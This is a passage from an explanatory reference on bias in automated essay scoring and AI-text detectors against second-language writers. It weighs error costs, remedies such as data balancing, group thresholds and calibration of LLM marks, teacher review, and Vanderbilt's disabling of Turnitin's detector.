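Answers 1 and 2 give the same complete explanation. Answer 1 uses plain words and has a grammatical error, but no reader would misunderstand it, so it deserves full marks for physics and nearly full marks for clarity. Answer 3 has the most sophisticated language of the four but is wrong. A detector that equated clarity with long words or complex syntax would wrongly rank answer 3 above answer 1, even if its score were labeled "clarity".

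In answer 4, "it" might mean sound, air or the radio signal. A low mark for clarity is fair, but not a low mark for physics, because the student may understand the phenomenon perfectly well even though the answer is weak evidence of it. A teacher could find out by asking "What can't go there?", but a detector that must score the text alone has no way to check. Even the best possible classifier can therefore do worse on a group whose answers are more often ambiguous.

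The practical solution is to score physics and clarity separately, and to define clarity by whether a reader can follow the explanation. The student then loses marks only once for each weakness. If one score covers both, answer 1 might lose marks for its grammar, and no one could tell whether the loss was for language or for science.

One objection is that scientific language is part of science. A student who uses "medium" and "vibration" correctly shows knowledge that a student who writes "sound go through" does not show. Avenia-Tapper and Llosa (2015), in *Construct Relevant or Irrelevant?*, argue that the relevance of complex language in a test depends on how well it matches the language people use when they learn and practise the subject. By that reasoning, a school can fairly assess scientific vocabulary that it has taught. This does not justify marking students down for everyday grammar,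 or letting a detector count vocabulary when the published criteria mention only understanding.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The same weak writing can lead to opposite errors. In the physics study, programs overlooked understanding that was there, while in 2023 AI-text classifiers reported cheating that had not happened. How much an error harms a student depends on what happens after a flag:

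| What a flag leads to | Harm of a missed case | Harm of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for showing an idea | The student loses marks for something they understand | The student gets undeserved marks and may not learn the idea |
| Extra teaching | The student goes without help | The student spends time on an unnecessary lesson |
| An investigation for cheating | A student who cheated gains an unfair advantage | The school accuses an honest student |

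A school that uses a classifier to choose students for extra teaching should usually accept more false alarms to avoid missing students who need help. If it uses one to detect cheating, it should accept more missed cases to avoid false accusations, because an accusation can do lasting damage and a student can't easily prove they wrote an essay. When detecting cheating, a higher true positive rate for second-language writers would not make up for a higher false positive rate. The AUC gap is not enough to judge either use, because groups with equal AUCs can still have different error rates.

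### Remedies and the evidence for them

Sha and colleagues tested whether training classifiers on equal numbers of posts from native and second-language speakers would reduce the performance gap between the two groups. Their six classifiers decided whether a forum post was about course content, and five did better on posts by native speakers. After the researchers equalised the numbers, the average gap, measured by ABROCA, fell from 0.058 to 0.043, with no general loss of accuracy.

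That average combines very different results. For one classifier, a support vector machine, ABROCA fell from 0.069 to 0.012. For two neural networks it hardly changed, and for logistic regression it rose from 0.032 to 0.043. The test set had only about 740 posts, and in simulations by Borchers and Baker, chance alone produced a median ABROCA of 0.03 to 0.04 with test sets of roughly that size. More importantly, second-language speakers had written 57% of the original posts, so balancing the data meant removing posts by the group that the classifiers served worse. A shortage of their posts cannot have caused the original gap, and it is hard to see why removing some would close it. More training texts may well help a group that really is scarce, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

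Lowering the threshold for one group, or correcting its scores, can reduce the number of cases missed in that group. Suppose a detector decides who gets extra help and has an AUC of 0.75 for 1,000 texts by second-language writers, of which 200 are positive. If the scores of positive and negative texts follow normal distributions with equal spread, lowering the threshold until the false positive rate rises from 10% to 30% increases the positives found from 74 to 134 and adds 160 false alarms. The change is worthwhile if missing a student who needs help is at least 2.7 times as harmful as helping a student who doesn't need it.

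To set a separate threshold for each group, the school would have to know each student's group, and two students with identical answers could get different decisions. A threshold based on the text's complexity avoids asking about first language, but it treats texts on either side of the cut-off differently, and students could learn to write for the lower threshold. Neither approach improves the ranking within a group.

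*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, 2026) recommends using a small set of human-marked essays to estimate and correct a language model's systematic errors in numerical marks, which avoids large-scale retraining. One correction for all essays would remove general leniency but leave differences between groups, and correcting each group separately requires more human marking. If machine and human marks typically differ by half a point, 100 essays from each of two groups would show the difference in their corrections to within about 0.14 points, which is precise enough to find a gap like the 0.3 points between European and East Asian language groups in Gayed's study. But Gayed warns that a developer must first establish that the gap is bias. If it reflects a real difference in quality, the correction would introduce an error.

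Schools often plan to have a teacher check the texts that a program scores with low confidence. This does not help when the program is wrong with high confidence. Feser and Tschisgale also point out that science teachers have a similar bias against weak language, so a teacher who reviews a low score may agree with it.

They suggest comparing the teacher's score with the program's and rechecking the text when the two differ. Suppose the teacher and the program each underestimate 20% of correct but badly worded explanations. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 4%, and they will disagree about 32%, which the teacher can reconsider. If the same explanations mislead both, both will be wrong about 20%, and comparing scores will not reveal those errors. The method also requires the teacher to mark every text, which removes much of the reason for using a program. Replacing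 the teacher with a second program would be cheaper, but all eleven methods in the physics study erred in the same direction.

The same researchers make a more promising proposal: send weakly worded explanations to a teacher with a reminder to judge the physics separately from the language. The measures of complexity in this reference could help select these explanations, although a short, plain answer is not necessarily a weak one. Nobody yet knows whether the reminder works. A school could test it by giving the reminder to half its teachers, having all of them mark the same answers, and comparing their marks with those of trained experts. In the physics study, the instruction to ignore language did not remove the pattern from the two language models' scores.

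Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI-text detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1% could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. The university also cited the evidence about non-native speakers. Switching off the detector is sensible when flags can lead to accusations of cheating, because a false alarm does severe harm and a teacher who reviews a flag has little independent evidence to go on.

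The case for withholding a detector is weaker when it offers hints or finds students who need help. Without it, some students would get feedback from a teacher who may share its bias, and others would get none. A school should compare the detector's errors on second-language writers with the errors of whatever would replace it. If the detector misses 40% of the second-language writers who need help and a busy teacher misses 60%, withholding the detector would leave more of them without help, even if it works better for their classmates.
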